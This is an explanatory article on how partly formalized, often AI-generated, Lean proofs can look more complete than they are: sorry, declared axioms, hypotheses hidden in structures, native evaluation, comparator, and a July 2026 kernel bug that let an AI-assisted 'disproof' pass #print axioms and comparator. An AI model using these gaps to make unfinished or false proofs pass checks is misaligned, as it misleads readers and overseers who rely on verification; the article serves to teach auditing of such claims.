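# Partial formalization of AI-generated mathematical proofs

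## What a proof assistant checks and what partial formalization leaves out

Partial formalization means checking some parts of a mathematical argument by computer and leaving the rest in ordinary prose or assuming it. It falls between the older methods of reading a proof and translating all of it into code that software can check step by step. Since 2025, AI systems have produced proofs faster than people can read them. Many of these proofs come with code that covers only part of the argument, so the code's value as evidence depends on which part it covers.

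### Informal proofs, proof assistants and Mathlib

An informal proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose for human readers. It skips steps that a trained reader can fill in, appeals to standard facts and cites theorems from other papers. This usually works, though readers can disagree about what counts as routine. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, surveyed reviews of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. One chapter of the manuscript called an optimization "direct" and omitted the calculation. Nobody had found an error there, but Sienicki and Sienicki concluded that the steps should appear on the page.

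*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, a computer does this checking with software called a proof assistant. There are many proof assistants, including Rocq, Isabelle and Metamath. Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the most popular among mathematicians.

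A person or an AI system using Lean writes a statement and then a proof script, which is a list of commands such as "simplify this expression" or "split into cases". As Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, Lean runs the script to build a proof object, an explicit record of the whole argument in Lean's underlying logic. A small program called the kernel then accepts or rejects that object. The commands can be elaborate, experimental or buggy without putting the result at risk, because whatever they produce still has to pass the kernel. The kernel can have bugs too, but other programs, such as Nanoda, which is written in the programming language Rust, can check the same proof object independently.

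Most formal proofs build on Mathlib, Lean's shared library. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) reports that it held 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in August 2026. About 770 people had contributed to it, and 60 reviewers, 28 of whom can accept contributions, examine what goes in. An author who needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can cite it from the library. The definitions probably matter even more here than the theorems, because if a formal statement uses only Mathlib's definitions, experts have already checked what its terms mean. Somebody still has to read any new definitions it needs.

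### Statement and proof

Lean treats the statement of a theorem and its proof as separate objects, whereas mathematicians tend to call either one "the theorem". A statement is a proposition, and Lean will compile any well-formed proposition, whether it is true or false. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a set of guidelines for people who believe they have proved something, notes that a user can easily define and name the statement that 2 + 2 = 5, but that doing so does not prove it.

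The number theorist Kevin Buzzard gave a subtler one in November 2026, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret claims of this kind. After importing Mathlib, the code defines a proposition with the name FermatsLastTheorem, as follows:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

In words, the statement is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. This is false, even though it compiles and looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and when a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, both sides are 0. The version in Mathlib's *Statement of Fermat's Last Theorem* rules out only solutions in which a, b and c are all non-zero.

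An error like this shows up as soon as anyone attempts a proof, because a sound kernel accepts no proof of a false statement. Misstatements that happen to be true are more dangerous. Mathlib contains a relaxed variant of Fermat's Last Theorem that permits certain solutions made from units, the elements that have a multiplicative inverse. The variant is equivalent to the original over the natural numbers, but it holds trivially over a field, where every non-zero element is a unit. The Lean names of the general forms differ by one apostrophe, so a careless reader could mistake a formal proof of the trivial statement for a proof of a deep theorem.

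A formula copied symbol by symbol from a paper may also mean something different in Lean because of Lean's conventions. To spare programmers bookkeeping, Lean returns 0 for division by zero and for 0 − 1 in the natural numbers. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a paper on using Lean in system identification, notes that "the kernel only checks proofs, not statements". Even when a proof is complete, readers have to judge whether the statement means what its author intended, a property known as faithfulness.

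### The forms of partial formalization

The phrase "formalized in Lean" covers at least six practices.

The smallest partial formalization covers only the final statement. Formal Conjectures, a Google DeepMind repository, collects such statements of conjectures. Lean checks only that the statement is well formed, so people must still read it to judge whether it expresses the intended claim, and must check the whole of any proof by reading. Formalizing a statement can still take serious work. In November 2026, a proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib because Mathlib did not yet contain the necessary definitions. A later proof can be checked against the fixed statement.

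A second practice is to formalize the step that worries people. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, publicly said it was important to check one of his own theorems in Lean; he was not entirely sure of the proof (Quanta Magazine, 2021). The Lean community's *Liquid Tensor Experiment* describes the first milestone, reached in June 2021, as a technical statement combining two numbered theorems from Scholze's notes. Until the project finished in 2022, Lean's kernel had checked that statement, but the argument from it to the main theorem still depended on human readers. The value of formalizing only one step depends on whether people doubted the right one.

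Authors also formalize a key lemma because it is the new part of the proof, or the part that is easy to express in Mathlib. *Parity of k-differentials in genus zero and one* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which proves a conjecture about counting, is an unusually clear example. For an odd number k of at least 3, let m = (k − 1)/2, and let N(n) be the number of pairs of whole numbers b₁ and b₂ between 1 and m whose sum exceeds m and for which b₂ and n·b₁ leave the same remainder on division by k. The conjecture is that N(n) is odd exactly when (k + 1)/4, rounded down, is odd, provided that neither n nor n + 1 shares a factor with k. For k = 3 and n = 1, there is one such pair and (3 + 1)/4 is 1, so both numbers are odd and the conjecture holds in this case.

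The proof first establishes the identity N(n) = F(n + 1) − F(n), where F(a) is the sum of (a·i + m)/k, with each term rounded down, for i from 1 to m. It then uses standard facts about Jacobi symbols from number theory to determine when F is odd. AxiomProver, an AI system from the company Axiom Math, found the argument and formalized the identity. The Jacobi-symbol lemma remained in prose, as did the geometric theorems that made the conjecture interesting, which an earlier paper had derived by assuming the conjecture. Chen and colleagues state that the geometry is outside the formal part, and they print the Lean statement with notes on its rounding and subtraction so that readers can compare it with the lemma it formalizes. Their appendix slightly overstates what was formalized when it calls the identity equivalent to the number-theoretic content of the conjecture, since the conjecture also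 needs the Jacobi-symbol lemma.

A formal result can also be a special case or corollary of the theorem in the paper. One of the papers OpenAI released in October 2026 offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960. The proof has no restriction on dimension, residue field or characteristic. Buzzard notes in his Xena post that the main theorem in the accompanying code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which he calls "already an impressive achievement". The kernel has checked the corollary, but a corollary can be true even if the theorem it was derived from is false. Readers therefore still have to check the proof of the general case, apart from any steps it shares with the formalized proof.

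A more ambitious approach is to formally prove the main theorem while taking cited results for granted. The code may list those results as hypotheses, which gives a conditional theorem, or declare them as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. *ABC implies that Ramanujan's tau function misses almost all primes* (2026) reports that AxiomProver formalized the paper's main theorem and two lemmas while assuming the *abc* conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of whole numbers with a + b = c, and one proposition from an earlier paper. The *abc* conjecture is an assumption of the theorem itself, as the title indicates, whereas the proposition is a result from the literature that the code does not re-prove. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), which AI agents largely wrote under a human author's direction, has Lean proofs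 of nearly all its own steps, but most of the comparisons it cites are hypotheses in the formal deductions.

*Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) defends this boundary by analogy with peer review, in which referees examine a paper's own proofs but generally do not re-verify every paper it cites. In a partial formalization, the kernel checks that the theorem follows from the assumptions as coded. Readers must still judge whether the cited results are true and whether the code states them correctly, with all their conditions. An error in either can be severe, because a false assumption may make any statement provable.

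Finally, there may be a complete formal proof of the main theorem, written after the prose proof and assuming nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms. This fully formalizes the theorem, but it may not check the written proof at all, since the formal proof can take another route. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, tried this with a small example, the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. They asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean. It returned a correct proof that used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and this proof compiled even though the written argument was wrong.

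A formal proof can also come before the informal one. For *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026), AxiomProver proved the central estimate in Lean from its statement alone, and the authors then had to work through the script and reconstruct its ideas for human readers. They remark that the formal proof does not at first glance resemble their narrative. It was about 3,500 lines long, with over 1,000 devoted to one conclusion of a classical theorem. The outline of a formal proof is also not always a good guide to its argument. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured a large collection of OpenAI's formal proofs and found that 40% were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib.

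Real projects mix these forms, often in one repository. Many also keep a blueprint, a prose plan that splits the proof into small lemmas and links each to its formal counterpart. In Lean's *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*, the entry for exponent 3 pairs one sentence of prose with a finished theorem from Mathlib. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) compares three papers with their Lean projects, item by item. Of 98 definitions, lemmas and theorems, seven had a faithful and complete formal version, and five had a faithful statement without a finished proof. Another 23 had only a counterpart that differed materially, 13 appeared only in the blueprint, and 50 had nothing. Three projects are a small sample, but they show that a reader can infer very little about how much of a paper has been formalized from the existence of a Lean repository.

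### The code, the paper and the announcement

Sienicki and Sienicki name three things that an announcement can conflate: the proposition in the code (T_formal), the theorem the manuscript states and argues for (T_published), and the broader achievement people attribute to it (C_advertised).

A Lean statement can differ from the paper's theorem only in the order of its quantifiers. In one of the projects that Venturim and colleagues examined, the paper requires a single positive constant c that works for every set A and every size N. The Lean statement introduces c after A and N, so c may depend on them. This makes the claim weaker, because c could shrink towards zero as N grows, making the bound trivial. Someone has to read both versions closely to find the difference, because rerunning the kernel will not reveal it.

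When a paper's result is announced, the questions become whether it is new, how much it matters and who deserves the credit. Sienicki and Sienicki report that three assessments of OpenAI's lower bounds for the permanent, a function of matrices, found no confirmed substantive error. The reviewers' main reservations were about originality, since some of the methods were already established. Even a complete formal proof would not address those reservations.

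### Why the question became pressing

Until recently, formalization took so much work that these distinctions had little practical importance. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on packing spheres in three dimensions, took about 20 work-years. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. used AI to produce a formal proof of the prime number theorem, though people had to step in whenever the system got stuck. A year later Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had generated in 11 days. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory trying to compile it, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

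The supply of prose proofs also grew. Benjamin Friedman reports in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that OpenAI released 722 articles on a single day in October 2026, after an average of three hours of model work on each result. The articles spanned much of mathematics, and fewer than half came with any Lean code. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues describe verification as a primary bottleneck. They add that language models make subtle errors that differ from people's usual mistakes, so referees used to human mistakes may look in the wrong places.

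There are roughly four views on what to accept in these conditions. Some people think that once a machine has checked the step experts doubt, people can check the rest by reading it. Others want a machine to check everything new in a paper but would let it assume published results, as a referee does. A stricter group accepts only a complete formal proof of a statement whose meaning a competent person has confirmed. Bastounis and colleagues, among others, agree that such a proof settles the theorem but deny that it shows the written argument is correct.

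## How unproved assumptions are tracked in Lean

Lean records the axioms each theorem depends on, and the command `#print axioms` lists them. This is usually the first command to run on a partial formalization, because it shows whether a theorem depends on a missing proof elsewhere in the code. But authors can also make assumptions without using an axiom, and then the list looks the same as for a finished proof.

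### `sorry` and declared axioms

In Lean, a proposition is a type, and its proofs are the elements of that type. An axiom asserts that a type has an element without constructing one. When an author writes `sorry` in place of a proof, Lean inserts the built-in axiom `sorryAx`, issues a warning and continues. This axiom supplies an element of any type, and therefore a proof of any statement, true or false. Lean also inserts `sorryAx` where a proof script fails partway.

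The warning concerns only the lemma containing the `sorry`. Later theorems can cite that lemma as if it were finished, and the editor gives them the same blue double tick as any other theorem. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the tick means the kernel has accepted a proof from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. `sorryAx` is one of those axioms. `#print axioms` is more informative because it traces every citation back to the underlying axioms.

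The following file, which needs no library, has one declared axiom, one lemma left as `sorry` and one theorem that uses both:

```lean
axiom cited_result (n : Nat) : 3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)

theorem doubted_step (n : Nat) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by
  sorry

theorem main_result (n : Nat) :
    3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) ∧ 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) :=
  ⟨cited_result n, doubted_step n⟩

#print axioms main_result
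```

The axiom states that 3 divides n(n + 1)(n + 2), and one can imagine that the author took it from a published paper. The lemma states that 2 divides n(n + 1). The theorem joins the two claims with "and", and its own proof, the line in angle brackets, has no gap. Lean prints:

`'main_result' depends on axioms: [cited_result, sorryAx]`

Both facts are true, but the file contains no proof of either. The declared axiom appears in the list under its own name, so a reader can look up its exact statement. `sorryAx` appears only once, however many lemmas are unfinished, and the list does not show which ones they are. If somebody proves `doubted_step`, `sorryAx` will disappear from the list without any change to `main_result`. `cited_result` will stay until a theorem replaces the axiom.

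Lean cannot check whether a declared axiom is true, or even whether it is consistent with the rest of the logic. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* chapter declares a false axiom and uses it to prove that 2 = 5. It also describes a mistake that a careful author could make, which is to adopt as an axiom a theorem that is correct in its original setting but false in Lean. In some programming languages, a function that works on lists of any type cannot inspect the type of the entries, so applying it before or after a change to every entry gives the same result. This is a well-known theorem in computer science, but taking it as an axiom in Lean leads to a contradiction, because Lean's classical logic allows a function that returns the empty list when the entries are natural numbers and leaves other lists unchanged.

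Most finished proofs print some axioms too. Three are standard:

- `propext` says that two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type known to be non-empty. Lean derives the law of excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false, with its help.
- `Quot.sound` says that related elements become equal when one forms a quotient, as when 1 and 13 become the same hour on a clock.

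Few mathematicians would object to these assumptions. Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that translates standard set theory into the kind of type theory Lean uses, and translates a version of that type theory back into set theory with additional inaccessible cardinals (a kind of very large infinity).

The list of standard axioms that Lean prints for a theorem can change for uninteresting reasons. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem for which Lean 4.35.0 lists `propext` and `Quot.sound`. For the same file, Lean 4.36.0 also lists `Classical.choice`, because the newer version found a different proof of a routine fact about equality. Authors who want to catch such changes can write the expected list into the file with `#guard_msgs`, which makes Lean report an error if the list changes.

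### Assumptions that the list does not show

An author can move the cited result from an axiom into the theorem itself:

```lean
theorem conditional_result
    (cited : ∀ n : Nat, 3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) (n : Nat) :
    3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) :=
  cited n

#print axioms conditional_result
```

Lean now prints `'conditional_result' does not depend on any axioms`. This is accurate, because the theorem states only that if 3 divides the product for every n, then 3 divides it for a given n. The hypothesis assumes everything that needed to be proved. This is easy to see here, but a research theorem may have a dozen hypotheses, most of them harmless, and the one that assumes the hard part looks like the others.

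There are good reasons to state a theorem with an unproved result as a hypothesis, as long as the author discloses it. RH atlas' *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a guide to the proof released that November, used Lean to check two implications from the proof separately, with the central estimate about primes as an explicit hypothesis. The guide states that the difficulty lies in that estimate, which the complete proof establishes elsewhere. A reader could not learn this from the axiom lists for the two implications alone.

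The assumption is harder to spot when it is inside a structure. Lean structures bundle data with conditions, and mathematicians use them constantly. A group, for instance, is a set with an operation and a proof that the operation obeys certain laws. An author can also define a structure called `Background` with `cited` as one of its fields. The theorem then starts from "let B be a `Background`", which looks like routine setup, and the axiom list doesn't show the assumption. To catch this, a reader has to open the definition and check whether anyone has constructed an instance. If no instance can exist, the theorem is vacuously true.

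A definition can also change what the theorem claims. Suppose someone formalizes Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, but defines "sum of two primes" without requiring the two numbers to be prime. The proof is then immediate, because n = 0 + n, and it needs no suspicious axiom. Real examples are less obvious. In *ProofVMM*, Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) came across the expression 12^(1/7) while using an AI agent on an open problem about multiplication. The base was a real number, but Lean interpreted 1/7 as division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 0, so the expression equalled 1, and Lean can prove this using only standard axioms.

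### Calculations done by compiled code

Some proofs need a long calculation, such as checking thousands of cases. Lean's kernel can do this, but slowly. Lean therefore has an option called native evaluation, which compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it and accepts the answer as an axiom. This is faster, but the reader has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its much smaller kernel.

Lean used to record every calculation done by compiled code under one axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since version 4.29, it has created a separate axiom for each calculation, with `_native` in its name. The *Axioms* chapter shows one for the claim that the numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500. An auditor can now read the exact claim that the compiled code is supposed to have established. An external checker still cannot redo the calculation, because it has no access to the compiler.

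The risk is that compiled code may return one answer for a function while the kernel can prove another. Together these give a contradiction, from which anything follows. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security firm, while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review, found such a mismatch in a function that extracts substrings. The mismatch let a few lines "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, with blue ticks in the editor. It affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. It was not a kernel bug, and printing the axioms exposes such a proof because the compiled step appears on the list.

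### Comparator

All of these checks assume that nobody is trying to cheat. Lean code can run arbitrary programs while it compiles, which can change notation, add a theorem without a kernel check, or tamper with other files. Buzzard compiled Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox because, as he notes on Xena, AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files. The Lean Language Reference separates honest proof attempts from malicious ones, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category, and recommends comparator for everything in that category.

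Comparator needs two files. The challenge file, which the person judging the proof writes or at least trusts, states the theorem with `sorry` as its proof. The solution file states the same theorem with a real proof. Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, describes the procedure:

1. It builds the challenge in a sandbox and exports the result to a plain format.
2. It does the same with the solution.
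3. It checks that the two statements agree, including every definition they use, directly or indirectly.
4. It checks that the proof uses only axioms on a permitted list, normally the three standard ones.
5. It runs the exported proof through the kernel again.

This closes the gaps described above, provided that the challenge is right. If the solution adds a hypothesis or alters a definition, the statements no longer match. A `sorry` anywhere in the proof brings in `sorryAx`, which is not on the permitted list, and native evaluation also brings in an axiom that is not permitted. But if the challenge itself contains a bad definition or an assumption that trivially implies the result, comparator will pass the proof. The challenge may also cover less than the paper's theorem, as in OpenAI's comparator challenge for Lech's conjecture.

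The documentation also warns about challenges that leave a definition for the solver to fill in. For example, a challenge might ask for a proposition that should be "true" or "false" depending on whether the Riemann hypothesis holds. A solver can define that proposition as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes it trivial to prove the two equivalent. Comparator would accept this, so someone has to check the solver's definition.

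### The kernel bug of July 2026

Comparator and `#print axioms` both depend on the kernel. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof", with no `sorry`, of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating whole numbers. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a proposition that should have no proof, which showed that the kernel was at fault.

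de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what had gone wrong. Lean lets users define a type by listing the ways to build its elements, and such a definition can be nested, like a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel translates nested definitions into a simpler form before it checks them. When a parameter played no part in building the elements, it vanished in the translation, and the kernel never checked what the author had put there. Kumar's code hid a badly formed expression in that spot. Ordinary Lean code could not have done this, because the layer of Lean that reads source files catches the error, but a program can send a definition straight to the kernel. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

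The usual checks would not have caught this bug in Lean's kernel. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used it to prove that 0 = 1, and `#print axioms` reported that the theorem depended on no axioms. leanchecker also accepted the proof, as expected, because it rechecks stored proofs with the same official kernel. The release note for the fix, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), says that the bug could also get past comparator.

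Kumar's proof also passed the independent checker nanoda. He used a week-old version with an unrelated bug that its developer had just fixed. The proof contained the one kind of bad expression that this version would accept, in a place the official kernel did not check. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

Paulson and de Moura drew different lessons from this. Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He thinks stored proof objects use a lot of memory for little benefit. De Moura replied, in effect, that the exploit had needed two different bugs in two programs, so a second kernel still helps if it is up to date. He also cited a later search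 in which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find several more mistakes in the official kernel, all of which nanoda caught. That seems a fairly good answer to Paulson, although these errors came from a deliberate search and not from a false theorem that people had believed.

de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Lean's command `lake check --paranoid` now runs a project through four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, which rules out programming mistakes of the Collatz kind. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. The guarantee still depends on the official kernel, which checked the proof about con-leche, and on the compiler that built con-leche, which could have a bug. A Rust translation, con-ron, is meant to guard against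 such a bug.

De Moura worried in October that external checking would not scale to projects with tens of millions of lines. But *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that several kernels accepted the 17-million-line proof in November.

Kernel bugs are probably not a major concern for someone reading a partly formalized paper. Breitner, who led the work on con-leche, had by December seen no AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). A formalization can omit a proof or assume a convenient hypothesis without exploiting a bug.

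### The Grasshopper problem

In *Using the Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, Lau (2026) closely examines one incomplete AI formalization of a problem from the 2009 International Mathematical Olympiad. A grasshopper starts at 0 and makes n jumps to the right, with distinct positive whole-number lengths. There are n − 1 forbidden points, and the sum of all the jumps is not one of them. The task is to show that the grasshopper can order its jumps so that it never lands on a forbidden point. The problem was the hardest that year, with a mean score of 0.168 out of 7.

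Lau gave the problem to Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, and asked for a complete proof, including every auxiliary lemma. After about eight hours, Aristotle returned a Lean file with four proved lemmas and a main theorem whose entire proof was `sorry`.

The lemmas belong to a sensible strategy, which scores each ordering by the sum of its landing points that are not forbidden and picks an ordering with the highest score. With jumps of 1 and 2 and a forbidden point at 1, the order 1, 2 scores 3, because only the final landing at 3 counts, while the order 2, 1 scores 2 + 3 = 5. If the chosen ordering still lands on a forbidden point after jump k, swapping jumps k and k + 1 changes only that landing point. The new point must also be forbidden, because otherwise the swap would produce a higher score.

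Aristotle proved this last fact, two lemmas on how a swap changes the landing points, and a lemma stating that the final landing point equals the sum of all the jumps. The remaining step was to show that the swaps produce at least n different forbidden points, a contradiction, since there are fewer than n. This step is harder because different swaps could lead to the same point, and it would have to use the fact that the jumps have different lengths.

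Aristotle's prose summary identifies the counting argument as the missing step, but the Lean file contains no formal statement of that argument and no proof that the theorem would follow from it. The main theorem does not use the four lemmas either. `#print axioms` would report `sorryAx` for the theorem, but it would report the same if only one easy line were missing. Nothing the kernel checks shows that the four lemmas bring the theorem closer to a proof, and the claim that they form most of one depends on Lau's and Aristotle's reading of the mathematics.

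A more useful partial file would have stated the counting step as a lemma, left that lemma as `sorry` and derived the main theorem from it. A reader would then know exactly what remained to be proved. Blueprints encourage this way of working.

### Grading a partial formalization

Mickus and Petkevičius propose a scale for recording such differences, the Proof Verification Maturity Model, or ProofVMM. It grades each claim separately, on five levels:

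| Level | What exists |
|---|---|
| 0 | A claim and a proof in prose only |
| 1 | A formal statement that compiles, with `sorry` as its proof or a declared axiom behind it |
| 2 | A proof with no gap of its own that relies on unfinished lemmas or on native evaluation |
| 3 | A complete proof, including everything it depends on, that uses only the three standard axioms and builds within a set memory limit |
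| 4 | A version written to Mathlib's standards that has passed its automatic checks and review by its maintainers |

Each claim gets two grades on this scale. The technical level, L_tech, depends only on the code. The credited level, L_cred, also depends on whether a person has compared the formal statement with its source and found that they agree. The difference, Δ = L_tech − L_cred, measures how far the code's apparent status exceeds what it has established about the original claim.

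For example, the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 holds for all non-negative a and b. If an AI agent states it with the right hypotheses and proves it fully, L_tech and L_cred are both 3, and their difference Δ is 0. If the agent proves it only for a and b of at least 1, `#print axioms` gives the same clean result and L_tech is still 3, but L_cred falls to 0 and Δ is 3 because the statement is weaker than the original. If a claim covers only a special case with fixed constants, and says so, L_cred can be at most 2.

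A theorem's technical level also depends on the lemmas it uses. Readers need to compare each unfinished lemma with the paper, because the rest of the proof assumes its statement is true. They can skip this check for a finished lemma, however odd it looks, because it cannot make a correctly stated theorem false.

On this scale, the Grasshopper theorem is at technical level 1. The example `main_result` above is at technical level 2, and its credited level is also 2 if its two unproved parts are stated correctly. `conditional_result` reaches technical level 3, but its credited level is 0 if the paper claimed the divisibility outright. This seems a little harsh, because a borrowed result lowers the credited level more as a visible hypothesis than as a declared axiom, although the reader must take the same thing on trust either way. Under the model, a formalization can still receive full credit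 when the source also states the result as an assumption, so an author can avoid the penalty by writing the paper's theorem in conditional form.

Mickus and Petkevičius tried the model on ten projects about multiplying whole numbers faster than the best known methods. The projects were on Prove2Me, a platform where people and AI systems formalize mathematics together. The platform marked 254 of 289 entries (88%) as proved and five of the ten projects as finished. Three of the finished projects established their full claim, and the other two covered only fixed constants. Of the five unfinished projects, two were faithful but lacked one lemma. The other three had Lean targets that claimed more than their proposals could establish, because the proposals relied on five unproved assumptions and the targets included none. One person compared all the statements, and Mickus and Petkevičius relied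 on the platform's own proof checks, so the exact grades are provisional.

In one recorded session, the AI model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash worked on one of those three targets and produced 21 theorems. All were free of `sorry` and relied only on standard axioms, but none helped to close the open goal. Two were about the wrong object, because the model had taken 1,152 to be the number of input vectors when it was the number of coefficients of a polynomial.

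## The view that formalizing the doubted step is enough

Formalizing a step usually takes much more work than reading it, so people who hold this view would formalize only the step most likely to contain an error. Suppose a proof has 20 steps. Nineteen of them have a 0.1% chance each of containing an error, and the last has a 10% chance. If errors occur independently, the chance of at least one is about 11.7%. A formal proof of the last step lowers this to about 1.9%. Formalizing the other 19 instead would probably take longer and still leave a 10% chance of an error.

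The case is much weaker with less favorable numbers. If each of the 19 easier steps had a 1% chance of error, formalizing the last step would only lower the total chance of error from 25.6% to 17.4%. So formalizing only the doubted step is enough only if experts are good at telling which steps are risky and readers check the others reliably.

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

The best-known project that began with an expert's doubt is the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Peter Scholze and Dustin Clausen had been developing condensed mathematics, which replaces topological spaces, the usual setting for studying continuity, with objects called condensed sets. This worked well for the p-adic numbers used in number theory, but the real numbers were harder. Scholze wrote in his challenge to the Lean community on December 5, 2020, that the hope of applying condensed mathematics to real functional analysis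 depended entirely on one theorem.

The theorem concerns real numbers 0 < p′ < p ≤ 1, a profinite set S (a limit of finite sets) and a p-Banach space V. The last of these is a complete space of vectors in which multiplying a vector by a number a multiplies its length by |a|^p. If M is the space of p′-measures on S, the theorem states that

Extⁱ(M, V) = 0 for every i ≥ 1.

Roughly, Ext groups classify the ways to build a larger object out of two given ones, apart from putting them side by side. According to the theorem, M and V can be combined only by putting them side by side.

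According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021), Scholze worked out the proof in a single week in July 2019, almost entirely in his head. He finished it on a Friday despite a hangover, because he did not think he could rebuild it after the weekend, and did not write it down until November. The hard part combines algebra with estimates that involve a hierarchy of constants. Its central statement contains the pattern "for all … there exists …" three times, so each constant can depend on earlier choices, and choosing them in the wrong order would break the proof.

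Scholze wanted a computer to check the proof because he considered the theorem so important that, as he wrote, "being 99.9% sure is not enough". He thought nobody else had dared to look at the details, and as far as he knew, every study group on condensed mathematics had stopped before reaching this proof. Other mathematicians would use the theorem as a black box, so a mistake could go unnoticed. He also knew that he could be persuasive when he was wrong. In selection exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad, he had twice received full marks for an incorrect solution. Later, some top mathematicians had accepted his proof of the weight-monodromy conjecture, but the proof turned out to contain a fatal mistake.

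Johan Commelin, then a postdoctoral researcher in Freiburg, led the formalization. He had asked Scholze for the public challenge because he worried that he would spend a year or two on the project and people would then say they already knew the theorem was true. He posted pieces of the proof on the Lean community's discussion board, and mathematicians picked the ones that suited them. Bhavik Mehta spent a week on Gordan's lemma, a result related to his work in combinatorial geometry. On May 29, 2021, Commelin finished the part Scholze was most unsure about.

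In a follow-up post on June 5, Scholze reported that Lean had verified the entire part of the argument he had doubted. His proof was correct apart from some small imprecisions. One concerned quotient spaces, where the length of an element is the infimum of the lengths of its representatives. The argument had overlooked that there may be no shortest representative. The oversight took only minor changes to fix, but it was the kind he had been worried about.

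The project also helped Scholze understand his own proof. Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, quote him saying he had been "unable to keep all the objects in my 'RAM'". While the team was formalizing the convex geometry behind Gordan's lemma, he realized that the key step was to turn a non-convex problem over the real numbers into a convex problem over the integers.

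Quanta Magazine overstated the result in July 2021 when it reported that Lean had verified Scholze's work as "100% correct" and that mathematicians could now rely on the theory. The main theorem still ended in `sorry`. According to a later status update from the Lean community, the team still had to build enough homological algebra to define the Ext groups in the theorem. It also had to connect real-valued measures to the spaces in the core, which use power series with integer coefficients.

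The written proof used Breen–Deligne resolutions, whose existence depends on results in homotopy theory that nobody had formalized. The team replaced them with a simpler construction of MacLane's, called Q′. This required proving that if Extⁱ(Q′(A), B) = 0 for all i ≥ 0, then Extⁱ(A, B) = 0 for all i ≥ 0. As far as the team knew, this lemma did not appear in the literature.

Lean accepted the main theorem on July 14, 2022, more than 13 months after the first milestone. The finished code had about 91,000 lines, according to the discussion of *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Commelin, 2022). Until then, an automatic test on the repository had confirmed only that the technical core was free of `sorry`. Commelin asked a colleague to extend the test to the main theorem, since "we can now make a stronger claim".

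I think the second half gives some support to both sides. Scholze's main doubts were gone by June 2021, and the extra year of work confirmed the theorem as he had stated it. But the part thought to be safer needed a lemma that nobody seems to have written down before, though only because the team had chosen a different route.

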